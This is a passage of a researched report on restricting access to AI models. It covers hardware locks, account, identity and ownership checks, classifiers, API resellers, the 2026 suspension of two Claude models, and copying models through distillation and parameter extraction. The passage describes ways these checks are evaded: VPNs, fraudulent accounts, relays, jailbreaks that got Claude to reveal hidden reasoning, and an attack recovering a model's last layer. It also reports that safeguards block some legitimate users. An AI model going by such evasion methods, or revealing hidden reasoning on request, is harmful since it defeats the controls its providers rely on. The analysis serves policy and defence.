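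Nvidia put revised limiters into later cards. In 2022 the mining company NiceHash produced software that restored full mining performance on cards with the second version of the limiter, and then 90 per cent on cards with the third, according to TechPowerUp. Ethereum stopped rewarding mining in September 2022. The following month, Nvidia issued a driver that removed the limit from the whole RTX 30 series, Digital Trends reported.

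Nvidia designed the chip, wrote the driver and controlled the updates, but it still could not maintain the limit. One reason was that the cards worked without contacting Nvidia, so the company could not make owners give up the faulty driver. Nvidia also stood to lose little if the limit failed, because a sale to a miner earned it as much as a sale to a gamer. A regulator that wants AI chips to stop working without a fresh licence would have to rely on manufacturers in a similar position, although a legal duty and the threat of penalties could make them more careful. The limiter's failure is therefore better evidence about leaked internal tools and weak incentives than about how strong a hardware lock could be.

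### How far the comparison holds for AI models

Biddle and colleagues wrote about goods sold to thousands or millions of nearly anonymous customers, and excluded military and industrial secrets. The weights of a closed model are closer to an industrial secret than to a film. Perhaps a few cloud companies and large customers hold them. These firms can screen staff and record who opens a file, and they have reason to fear a lawsuit. Biddle and colleagues also considered goods sold to corporations less exposed, because corporations mostly try to obey the law and police their own networks.

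Marking each copy is also more practical when there are few holders. Biddle and colleagues discuss hidden fingerprints that identify the buyer of a film, but they expect these to be expensive for mass sales and note that someone with several copies could combine them to damage the mark. A developer that supplies ten data centres could give each a slightly different version of the weights, and a thief would need copies from at least two to compare them. A fingerprint can show where a leak came from, but it cannot stop anyone from running the leaked model. If a carmaker installs a model in a million vehicles, the developer, like the DVD studios, has to protect copies held by a very large number of people.

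The size of a model's weights offers limited protection against copying, because data centres already have fast connections. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte, as much as twenty 50-gigabyte Blu-ray discs, and takes a little more than two hours to copy at one gigabit per second. The size of films delayed piracy until connections improved. In 2002, when most people still used 56-kilobit modems, a single 4.7-gigabyte DVD would have taken nearly eight days to download.

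The need for costly hardware is a more durable obstacle. A darknet is useful only to people with devices that can play what it distributes, and everyone who wanted a pirated film already owned one. A trillion-weight model needs a server with several data-centre chips, so most people could do little with a stolen copy. The leaked HDCP key was similarly of little direct use to people who could not build hardware. People could rent a server to run a stolen model, but the rental company might notice what they were running. However, companies and states have suitable machines or can get them, and smaller models run on ordinary computers.

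The comparison is least reassuring on the value of a single copy. A studio suffers from a cracked film only when many people share it, but someone who steals a leading AI model gets the result of the developer's whole investment and can benefit without sharing it. A rival company or a foreign government would probably prefer to keep it secret. A lock that confines each break to one device is therefore quite good for a film studio but may be of little use to an AI developer, because breaking one device can expose the entire model. A leading model also justifies a far more expensive attack than any game does.

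Delay could still be valuable. Models lose their lead quickly, and if free alternatives catch up within four to seven months, as the British estimate for cyber capabilities suggests, a lock that holds for half a year protects a model for much of the time it is ahead. The delay would also give software companies time to repair flaws that the model could help attackers find. But nobody knows beforehand how long a lock will last. Volckmann found nothing that predicted which games would be cracked early. A publisher that releases ten games a year can offset early cracks with games whose protection lasts longer, but an AI developer may have only one leading model.

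Developers may also lack the legal remedy that Denuvo used. The DMCA protects locks on copyrighted works, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that model weights qualify for copyright.

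## Limits on a hosted model by place, customer and use

Every use of a hosted model goes through its provider, which can refuse requests from people its rules exclude. Before answering a request, the provider can check its content, the network address it came from, the account that sent it, and the person or company behind that account. The provider also chooses which data centre processes the request. Providers differ in the order and strictness of these checks.

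### Network address and account

Every request arrives from a network address, a number that identifies an internet connection, and commercial databases match most of these numbers to countries. OpenAI publishes a list of countries where it supports its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to its models. It may block or suspend customers who use the service, or offer it to others, in places not on the list. According to OpenAI's *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?*, people who try to open an account or create an access key from such a place get an error message.

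The IP address a provider sees belongs to the last machine that forwarded the request, which may be far from the person who wrote it. A virtual private network (VPN) can send a user's traffic through a computer in another country, so the provider sees only that computer's address. Ordinary business software can have the same effect, for example when a company's server in Singapore forwards questions from users in Shanghai. A provider can block the addresses of known VPN services, but this also blocks people who use a VPN for work or privacy.

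OpenAI tightened its location checks in 2024. It appears to have been serving API requests from China, Iran, Russia and several other countries that it did not officially support, according to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*. In June it warned developers that it would block this traffic, starting on 9 July according to The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July*. Alibaba and Zhipu, two Chinese AI developers, promptly invited the affected customers to switch to their products, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Chen wrote in the South China Morning Post that people in mainland China and Hong Kong were already using VPNs and third-party apps to get around the limits, and that developers were sending their requests through servers elsewhere. The Decoder also describes a developer who wanted to comply but could not tell which of his several access keys the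 forbidden traffic was using.

An access key, or API key, is a secret string of characters that a program sends with each request so that the provider knows whose account to charge. A valid key proves only that the sender has it. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports findings by the security firm Bitsight that stolen keys power an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums. Payment details have a similar weakness, because a bank card gives a name and a country, but the cardholder may be paying for somebody else's use.

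Accounts are more useful for detection because they build up a history. If one customer's requests suddenly arrive from five countries, or a small design studio starts sending millions of requests, the provider can investigate and close the account.

### Identity and ownership

In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations to verify their identity before they could use some of its advanced models, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported. Anthropic started asking some Claude users for identification a year later, according to TechRadar. Both companies require original government-issued photo ID, not a scan or screenshot, and may ask for a selfie to compare with it.

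Anthropic also asks organisations for a legal name, an address and a registration number, according to *Identity verification on Claude*. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may compare a business's details with official registration or tax records, and each individual can verify only one account or organisation. The one-per-person limit makes it harder for resellers to operate, since someone who wants a hundred verified accounts needs a hundred people willing to show their documents.

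A successful identity check establishes that somebody who resembled the photograph had the document that day, but not who will use the account later. It may not establish the person's nationality either, because Anthropic accepts driving licences and OpenAI accepts residence permits, both of which foreigners can hold.

A provider also has to check who owns its corporate customers. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), published on 4 September, Anthropic said that firms from China and other restricted regions were getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. It therefore banned any organisation controlled through ownership from an unsupported region, wherever the organisation operates. The ban includes entities more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. Anthropic argued that governments there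 can compel these companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that the companies might use Claude's answers to train competing models. The rule could affect companies including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder.

A provider has to trace shareholdings from one register to the next to find out who owns a company, because network addresses and passports don't show this, and some registers do not list the final owner. The 50 per cent threshold can also miss some cases of control, since an investor with 40 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint the directors may well control a company. Anthropic did not explain how it would determine who owns or controls a company.

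Other providers set different limits. In July 2026 Il Sole 24 Ore reported that OpenAI and Google had confirmed selling model access to overseas subsidiaries of Chinese groups, in places such as Singapore. The US government accused the groups of links to the Chinese military, but the sales were legal. OpenAI did not allow direct access from within China, though it authorised certain Chinese-owned companies to use its tools. A subsidiary in Singapore could therefore be an approved OpenAI customer even though Anthropic barred it. OpenAI's policy may have changed since. Yubico, a maker of security keys, mentions in *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* that OpenAI is tightening access for high-risk entities and jurisdictions.

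### The data centre

The checks on customers all rely on inference from documents and connections, whereas the provider itself chooses where the model runs. Technology therefore enforces limits on the model's location better than any other restriction on a hosted model.

When a provider lets customers choose a processing region, how strictly that limit holds depends on the provider's setup. Many online services send work to another region when the first is busy or has failed, so a provider that enforces a strict limit has to prevent this and accept more interruptions. Staff in other countries may also be able to manage the machines remotely. Customers cannot check any of this from the model's answers, which read the same wherever they are computed, so they have to rely on the contract and on auditors.

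Hosting a model in many countries also raises the risk of theft, since every new site holds another copy of the weights. In a 2025 document on security for OpenAI for Countries, its programme of partnerships with other nations, OpenAI said it was consulting US officials, including those in charge of export controls.

A provider that controls the machines can keep its other safeguards running. OpenAI used this argument to defend its 2026 contract with the US Defense Department, whose terms Anthropic had refused. It called its limits on military use "more enforceable" because the contract allows the models to run only in the cloud, not on equipment in the field, so OpenAI's safety software stays in place and its security-cleared staff remain involved. OpenAI had a deal to defend, but the technical point is sound as long as the department cannot run the weights without the company.

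### Classifiers

The provider can also examine the request itself with a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories. Here the classifier estimates how likely a request or an answer is to belong to a forbidden category, such as help with breaking into computers. If the likelihood is high, the provider can refuse to answer or pass the request to a weaker model. OpenAI announced a second stage for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released to selected customers in June 2026. In higher-risk cases, a larger model reviews the conversation and can withhold the answer, according to Fortune (2026).

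An example with invented figures shows why a second stage helps. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are malicious, and that a classifier catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will catch 99 malicious requests and flag 9,999 innocent ones, so about 99 per cent of its alarms will be false. If a slower and more careful model then clears 95 per cent of the false alarms without missing any real ones, about 500 innocent requests will remain blocked, which is still about five out of six blocked requests. A provider can lower the classifier's sensitivity to block fewer innocent requests, but more malicious ones will then get through.

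Some users disguise requests to get past a model's safeguards, which is called jailbreaking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which yield some forbidden information in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of abilities. According to the statement, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before release, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still expects that someone eventually will, and suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant. It aims to keep jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to detect successful ones quickly, and it stores Fable customers' data for 30 days to help with this.

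Since a classifier cannot judge a user's purpose, OpenAI gives some people wider access after checking who they are. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, applicants to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme go through an identity check that includes a government document. Individual members must also log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device, and OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to comply. Those who do not comply return to standard access.

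The device keeps out a thief who has only a member's password, although a member could still lend the device to someone. Members are also limited to asking about systems they own or have permission to test. Requests rarely include proof of that permission, so OpenAI depends largely on having chosen members who will follow this rule.

### Resold access

A reseller can defeat most checks on customers by opening accounts that pass them, then selling access to people who would not pass. Each buyer sends requests to the reseller's server, or relay, which forwards them under the reseller's API key. The provider sees the relay's address and the reseller's payment details. Its classifiers still examine whatever the relay forwards, but if they detect misuse, the provider can close only the reseller's account and may never learn who the buyer was.

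In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, services that resell closed models in restricted regions without disclosing how they obtain them. In the published code of papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024, 21 of the 92 projects that used a language model's API relied on at least one such service. Wider searches found 17 services and 187 papers that had used them. Most of these papers came from institutions in places where access is restricted, such as China. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 had shut down by the time the paper was published.

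The buyers did not always get the model they paid for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model offerings from three of the services with a fingerprinting method, which compares a model's characteristic answers with those of known models, and 11 failed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official service, but only about 37 per cent through the resellers. A reseller has probably swapped the model if the answers match a specific other model, but a fingerprint mismatch alone doesn't prove it. Some buyers are probably getting a cheaper substitute, so counts of resellers overstate how far access to the best models leaks.

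In a later test of newer models, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 from 20 relays and compared the answers with official ones. Answers from at least one of the two models differed noticeably at seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and at two of the other ten. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 results had changed.

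Relays also put buyers at risk because they can read and alter everything that passes through them. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more units of input text than the official service did for identical requests. Wu and colleagues did not choose the relays at random, and they sent every request from the United States, so their results are weak evidence of how well relays evade country blocks. But 11 of the 20 relays passed the first round, which suggests that buyers can often get something close to the real model.

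The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has linked resellers to crime. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, it reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC did not estimate how many attackers used resold access and how many used open models, which account checks do not cover.

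### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer and left its other models running. Anthropic said it had deployed the model in dispute to hundreds of millions of people.

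The order applied to foreigners inside the United States because export rules treat giving them controlled technology there as sending it abroad, which is called a deemed export. Anthropic said it had to disable the models for everyone to be sure of complying. It probably had no quick way to sort customers by nationality, since it had asked only some of them for identification, and even a verified business account may serve employees of many nationalities. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they now needed controls that assess users' nationality.

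The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company replied that other public models could find the same flaws and that defenders make such requests every day.

Access came back in stages. In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group that included cyber defenders, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*. OpenAI meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, but said this should not become the long-term default. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 30 June that exports of Fable 5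 and Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence. Bove (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, it did so on the platforms it controls, such as its API and its programming tool Claude Code.

Anthropic cut off every user of two models without needing their cooperation, which Meta could not have done with Llama. Users kept the answers they already had but could get no new ones. The shutdown was possible because one company controlled access to the weights and obeyed the law. It was far broader than the order, which concerned only foreign nationals, because Anthropic could block everyone but apparently could not single out the people the government wanted to exclude.

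### Costs to legitimate users

American customers lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks, although the order did not concern them. Everyday checks also block people whom the rules allow. Anthropic acknowledges that many users find Fable's safeguards too broad. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, reported that when the model returned in July, the company passed some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to its older model Opus 4.8.

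Identity checks can fail because of a blurred photograph or a damaged card. OpenAI says its staff cannot override a result and that it gives no further details about a decision, although people who fail keep the access they already had. Anthropic allows several attempts and offers a form for people who still fail. In *[Help] "Organization could not be verified"*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one customer describes being locked out after two attempts with a valid document that had a slightly old photograph. Complaints like this one show that errors happen, but neither company's help page gives the share of honest applicants who are rejected.

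Users who pass the identity check still give up some privacy. Persona, the company that checks documents for Anthropic, keeps the ID and selfie images, and Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic says it does not train models on this data. Fable's 30-day storage rule affects users' conversations, which may include a hospital's records or a company's unreleased code. Anthropic concedes that the rule has "real costs" in its dealings with customers.

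Rules by country and ownership exclude people for reasons unrelated to their conduct. An accountant at a German firm loses access to Claude if a Chinese group buys most of the firm's shares, even if her work stays the same. Researchers in unsupported countries may turn to resellers and then publish results about a model they never used. In *Request to Review and Enable OpenAI Services Access for Users in Syria*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a user pointed out that the United States and the European Union had lifted their sanctions on Syria and asked when people there could use ChatGPT.

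## Copying a hosted model through its answers

The checks on a hosted model control who gets an answer, but not what people do with it afterwards. Someone who collects enough answers can copy part of the model. One method is distillation, which trains another model on the answers to give it some of the original's abilities. Another is parameter extraction, which calculates some of the original's weights from its responses.

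Distillation and parameter extraction, both often called "model theft", produce different things. Distillation produces a working model that has its own weights and may differ from the original in size and design. Parameter extraction recovers the original's weights almost exactly, but the best-known attack on large language models recovered only one layer, which cannot answer questions by itself. Someone who steals the weight files gets the whole model, but that requires breaking into a computer rather than asking the model questions.

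Neither kind of copy carries the original's restrictions. The provider's account checks, filters and choice of data centre apply only to its own servers, and a copy runs on the copier's machines. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the safeguards on its Claude models do not transfer to distilled copies. The company also found in its own research that a distilled model can help people gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the answers it learned from contain little about either. The law may not help much, since Henderson and Lemley consider bans on training rival models among the contract terms least likely to survive in a US court.

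### Recovering weights from answers

By 2016 companies such as BigML and Amazon were hosting simple prediction models for their customers. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) showed that outsiders could copy some of these models by querying them. The services returned a confidence score with each prediction, such as a probability of 0.87 that an email is spam. For the simplest models, each score gives an equation whose unknowns are the model's weights, so an attacker with enough scores can solve for the weights. Leaving out the scores made copying less effective but did not prevent it, because an attacker could still train an imitation on the predictions alone, which is in effect distillation.

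Researchers later recovered small neural networks almost exactly, but their methods did not work on commercial language models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) give several reasons in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Language models take words as input, and an attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount to see how the output changes. The models also contain components that the older methods could not handle, and they are orders of magnitude larger.

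Carlini and colleagues therefore started at the other end of the model and recovered its last layer. OpenAI let them try this on five of its models and confirmed that the widths they found (the number of values a model passes to its last layer) were exactly right.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
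| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The estimates are for models whose full layer the researchers chose not to extract because they wanted to keep the weights secure. OpenAI asked them not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

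Answers can reveal a layer's size because of the last step in a language model's calculation. The model condenses the text so far into a list *g* of *h* numbers, where *h* is the width. The last layer, a grid of weights *W*, turns that list into scores *z* = *Wg*, one for each token (a word or part of a word) in the model's vocabulary. In one version of Meta's LLaMA, *h* is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Each set of scores therefore contains 32,000 numbers but can vary in only 4,096 independent ways, because *g* determines them all. Someone who collects enough sets of scores can work out *h*. Similarly, dots on a flat sheet of paper held up in a room each have three coordinates, but measuring enough of them shows that they vary in only two directions.

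This layer is a small part of the model. In the LLaMA version with 7 billion weights, it holds 4,096 × 32,000, or about 131 million, which is under 2 per cent of the total. In the version with 65 billion, the share is about 0.4 per cent. The copied layer is also scrambled, because *W* and the list *g* could change in ways that cancel out and leave the answers the same. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing this layer. A rival would mainly learn the model's width, which gives a rough idea of its total size.

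The attack relied on two features that OpenAI and Google offered to programmers. One gave the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens, and the other let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. After Carlini and colleagues warned them, both companies changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Such changes can hinder customers who used the second feature for legitimate work, such as keeping a model's output within set limits. A ban on combining the two features would keep each available separately and make the attack about ten times as expensive. Another team found the same weakness at about the same time, so secrecy would probably not have protected anyone for long.

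Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract weights from layers before the last one, because the calculations in those layers are not simple multiplications. The extraction attacks on Claude and GPT models reported in 2026 recovered hidden text rather than more weights. A company that wants a working model would gain much more from distillation.

### How distillation works

A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities. In distillation, a developer collects answers from a strong model, called the teacher, and adjusts the weights of another model, the student, to make it more likely to write the same answers. Training minimises the average of −log *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability the student gives to a teacher's answer *x*. This penalty becomes very large when *p*(*x*) is close to zero, so the student learns to give some probability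 to everything the teacher does, including approaches the student would otherwise almost never have used.

The most useful answers for training a student model include a reasoning trace, the working that many models write out before their final answer. A trace for a maths problem gives the student a method it can use on other problems, as well as the answer to that one.

Developers regularly distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The disputes concern companies that distil someone else's model without permission.

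### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic made the first detailed accusation on 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting its models' answers.

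In September Anthropic named seven companies and gave much larger numbers for some of them.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure | |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
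| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The seventh company, SenseTime, bought records of other people's Claude conversations from data vendors. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' questions to Claude, presented the answers as its Kimi model's, and kept some of them for training. One of those customers, who Anthropic believes is affiliated with the Chinese army, unknowingly sent surveillance records about a person in Chengdu to Anthropic, an American company.

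The numbers do not measure how much any student model learned. Companies also used Claude to help with their own training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and DeepSeek had Claude grade answers. Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses, details attached to requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Outsiders cannot check its records. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it supports limits on chip exports to China.

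On 8 September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made similar accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

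Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile with other facts. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model. It also says Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic's report of the same month mentions Fable in only one distillation case, which concerns Zhipu. These discrepancies don't undermine the general accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for which models were used to train which others.

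China denies the accusations. The day after the advisory appeared, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). She attributed China's progress to its "high level of self-reliance" and international cooperation, China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026) reported. Chinese officials have also defended distillation itself, and in talks in July they reportedly described it as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026).

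The American agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate technique, so the dispute is mostly about permission. Lichtenberg (2026) describes it in Fortune as a debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Using false identities and stolen payment cards is clearly fraud. It is harder to say what is wrong with training a model on answers that someone has paid for, especially when the companies complaining trained their own models on other people's work. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing American AI companies over that training.

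### How much distillation explains

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation contributes to the quality of Chinese models. Reuters quotes an unnamed US official who says Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. Anthropic says their rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models.

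Experiments on small models suggest that distillation helps a weak student more than a strong one. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning alone with distillation followed by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. On three sets of maths problems, Llama-3.2-3B initially solved 2.2 per cent. It reached 24.3 per cent with reinforcement learning alone and 30.5 per cent when distillation came first. Qwen2.5-3B started at 64.5 per cent and reached 72.6 per cent with reinforcement learning alone and 73.1 per cent with distillation first. Distillation therefore added about six percentage points for the weaker model and half a point for the stronger one.

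These results fit the view that distillation is one factor among several, but they cannot settle the argument. The students had at most 3 billion weights and the teacher only 14 billion. A student may gain much more from a leading American model. The companies accused of distilling also mostly wanted skills in programming and long tasks, which the experiment did not cover.

### Limiting requests and linking accounts

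The simplest defence is a rate limit, which *Deep Learning Model Security* (2024), a survey, describes as a cap on the requests one user or network address can make in a given time. Anthropic's figures show why this does little against a company with thousands of accounts. The 16 million exchanges it reported in February come to about 670 per account over the whole campaign. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or five to six per account per day. Alibaba's operation made nearly 3 million exchanges on its busiest days from more than 3,500 accounts, but even that is about 860 per account per day, which a programmer running automated tools could plausibly match. A limit strict enough to stop Moonshot would make the service useless to ordinary customers.

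Detection works better when a provider looks at many accounts together. Tens of thousands of near-identical requests for help with a data analysis stand out when they come from hundreds of accounts, even though any one of them would be unremarkable. Anthropic looks for such repetition, for shared payment methods and for coordinated timing. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic also tries to trace accounts to an organisation so that it can ban them together.

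The bans have had limited effect, partly because the distiller already has the answers by the time the provider closes the accounts. When Anthropic closed a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. One reseller managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Javaheri and colleagues think existing methods probably detect most campaigns only in hindsight, although they consider analysing many requests together the most promising defence.

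Two of the methods Anthropic describes leave much less of a pattern to find. Moonshot forwarded its customers' questions, so those requests came from real people with ordinary problems. SenseTime bought recorded conversations, so it sent no requests for them. A provider can look for the resellers who record and sell such conversations, but the requests they record may be normal.

Detection also has drawbacks for honest customers. The provider has to store requests and compare them across accounts, which Carlini and colleagues describe as a significant privacy risk. The NSA, CISA and FBI want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to share what they find, so more companies would see signs of what a customer is doing. Anthropic may ask customers whose accounts look suspicious to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail to.

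### Hiding the reasoning

Reasoning traces are the best training material, so many providers hide them and show the user only the final answer and a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic also returns an encrypted reference to the full trace, which lets Claude continue its work in a later request without showing the customer the trace.

Distillers have found ways around this. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek got Claude to turn the encrypted references back into readable reasoning. Another company tried more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique for making Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Anthropic responded with Fable 5.1, which stops new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to extract the reasoning.

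Even a summary that leaks nothing by accident may contain enough information to train a student model. Javaheri and colleagues collected summaries and answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, and had a weak, freely available model write out reasoning to match. This reasoning only had to be about as useful for training as the original model's, not identical to it. For Claude and GPT, they also trained students on the full hidden traces, which they had obtained through a separate weakness. After reinforcement learning, these students did about as well as those trained on the reconstructed reasoning. There were no full traces from Gemini to compare, because Google had already closed that weakness.

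In a test with an open-weight teacher, the student trained on rebuilt reasoning did worse immediately after distillation than the one trained on full traces, but the gap almost disappeared after reinforcement learning. Someone who tested only the first stage would have concluded that summaries protect the model. The gap probably shrank because distillation only needs to make the student try a good approach occasionally, and reinforcement learning then strengthens the attempts that succeed.

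Summarizing a model's reasoning still makes a distiller do extra work, though Javaheri and colleagues consider that work minor. Summaries can also prevent the model from revealing passwords that appear in its reasoning. But customers can no longer read the full reasoning behind an answer they may need to check.

### Answers that make poor training data

A provider can also show the reasoning but alter it so that a student model learns little from it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced the best-known method. Before the teacher model chooses each token, the method uses a small stand-in model to estimate which tokens would help a student, and lowers their scores. This favours tokens that are still plausible under the teacher model but less useful for training. In the original tests, students learned significantly less from the altered traces than from ordinary ones when the teacher's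 accuracy was the same.

Later tests by Javaheri and colleagues were less favourable. They applied the method to a small teacher at three strengths, which cut its performance by 10, 30 and 86 per cent. They think even a 10 per cent cut, such as from 80 problems solved out of 100 to 72, would be too much for a commercial service. The students did worse right after distillation, as intended. But after reinforcement learning, those trained on the two milder versions almost caught up with a student trained on unaltered answers, and they did better than a model that had received reinforcement learning alone. Only the strongest version had a lasting effect, essentially because it had made the teacher very bad.

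A test that counts only correct answers may also miss damage that a customer would notice when reading the model's reasoning. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that a teacher using antidistillation sampling can reach the right answer through garbled reasoning, for instance by switching to another language after a question in English. The paper therefore proposes also judging such defences by how fluent and usable the reasoning remains.

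A distiller can also notice odd reasoning and discard the altered answers. The American agencies say that Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect countermeasures. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to make detection harder by changing only a few influential passages and leaving the rest coherent. But the less a method changes, the more useful the answers remain for training, and reinforcement learning can make use of quite imperfect examples.

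The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering answers only when a provider suspects malicious distillation. This would spare most customers and make the strongest alterations practical, because only suspects would receive them. But its success would depend on the detection methods. A customer suspected by mistake would unknowingly pay for deliberately worse answers, which seems worse than an open refusal.

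### Watermarks that a student inherits

A watermark is a pattern in a model's output, such as a slight preference for certain words, that readers do not notice but a statistical test can find. A student model trained to imitate many watermarked answers may pick up the same pattern. The provider of the original could then prompt a suspected copy and test its answers for the pattern, gathering evidence without seeing the student's training data or weights.

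The pattern may not survive rephrasing or further training. Javaheri and colleagues note that subtle patterns in generated text often break when someone rephrases it. Distillers already rewrite much of what they collect, as Zhipu did when it cleaned reasoning traces before training on them. Javaheri and colleagues also say that all the earlier research they know of, including a 2026 paper on fingerprints for distilled models, tested student models straight after distillation, so that research leaves open whether a mark lasts through reinforcement learning.

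A watermark found in a student model would be evidence that someone trained it on the provider's answers, but not necessarily that its developer broke a rule, since the answers might have come from a public collection or a reseller's records. A provider could use the evidence in a lawsuit or to persuade a government to act, but the watermark would not stop the student model from working.

### When the answers are the product

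Every defence is limited because a good answer is useful to customers and distillers for the same reason. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks for the steps of a mathematical proof. A distiller may ask for the same proof to train a model, and leaving out steps harms both. A provider therefore can't fully prevent others from copying an ability while selling it to the general public. It can make copying slower and more expensive, and it can refuse to sell some abilities.

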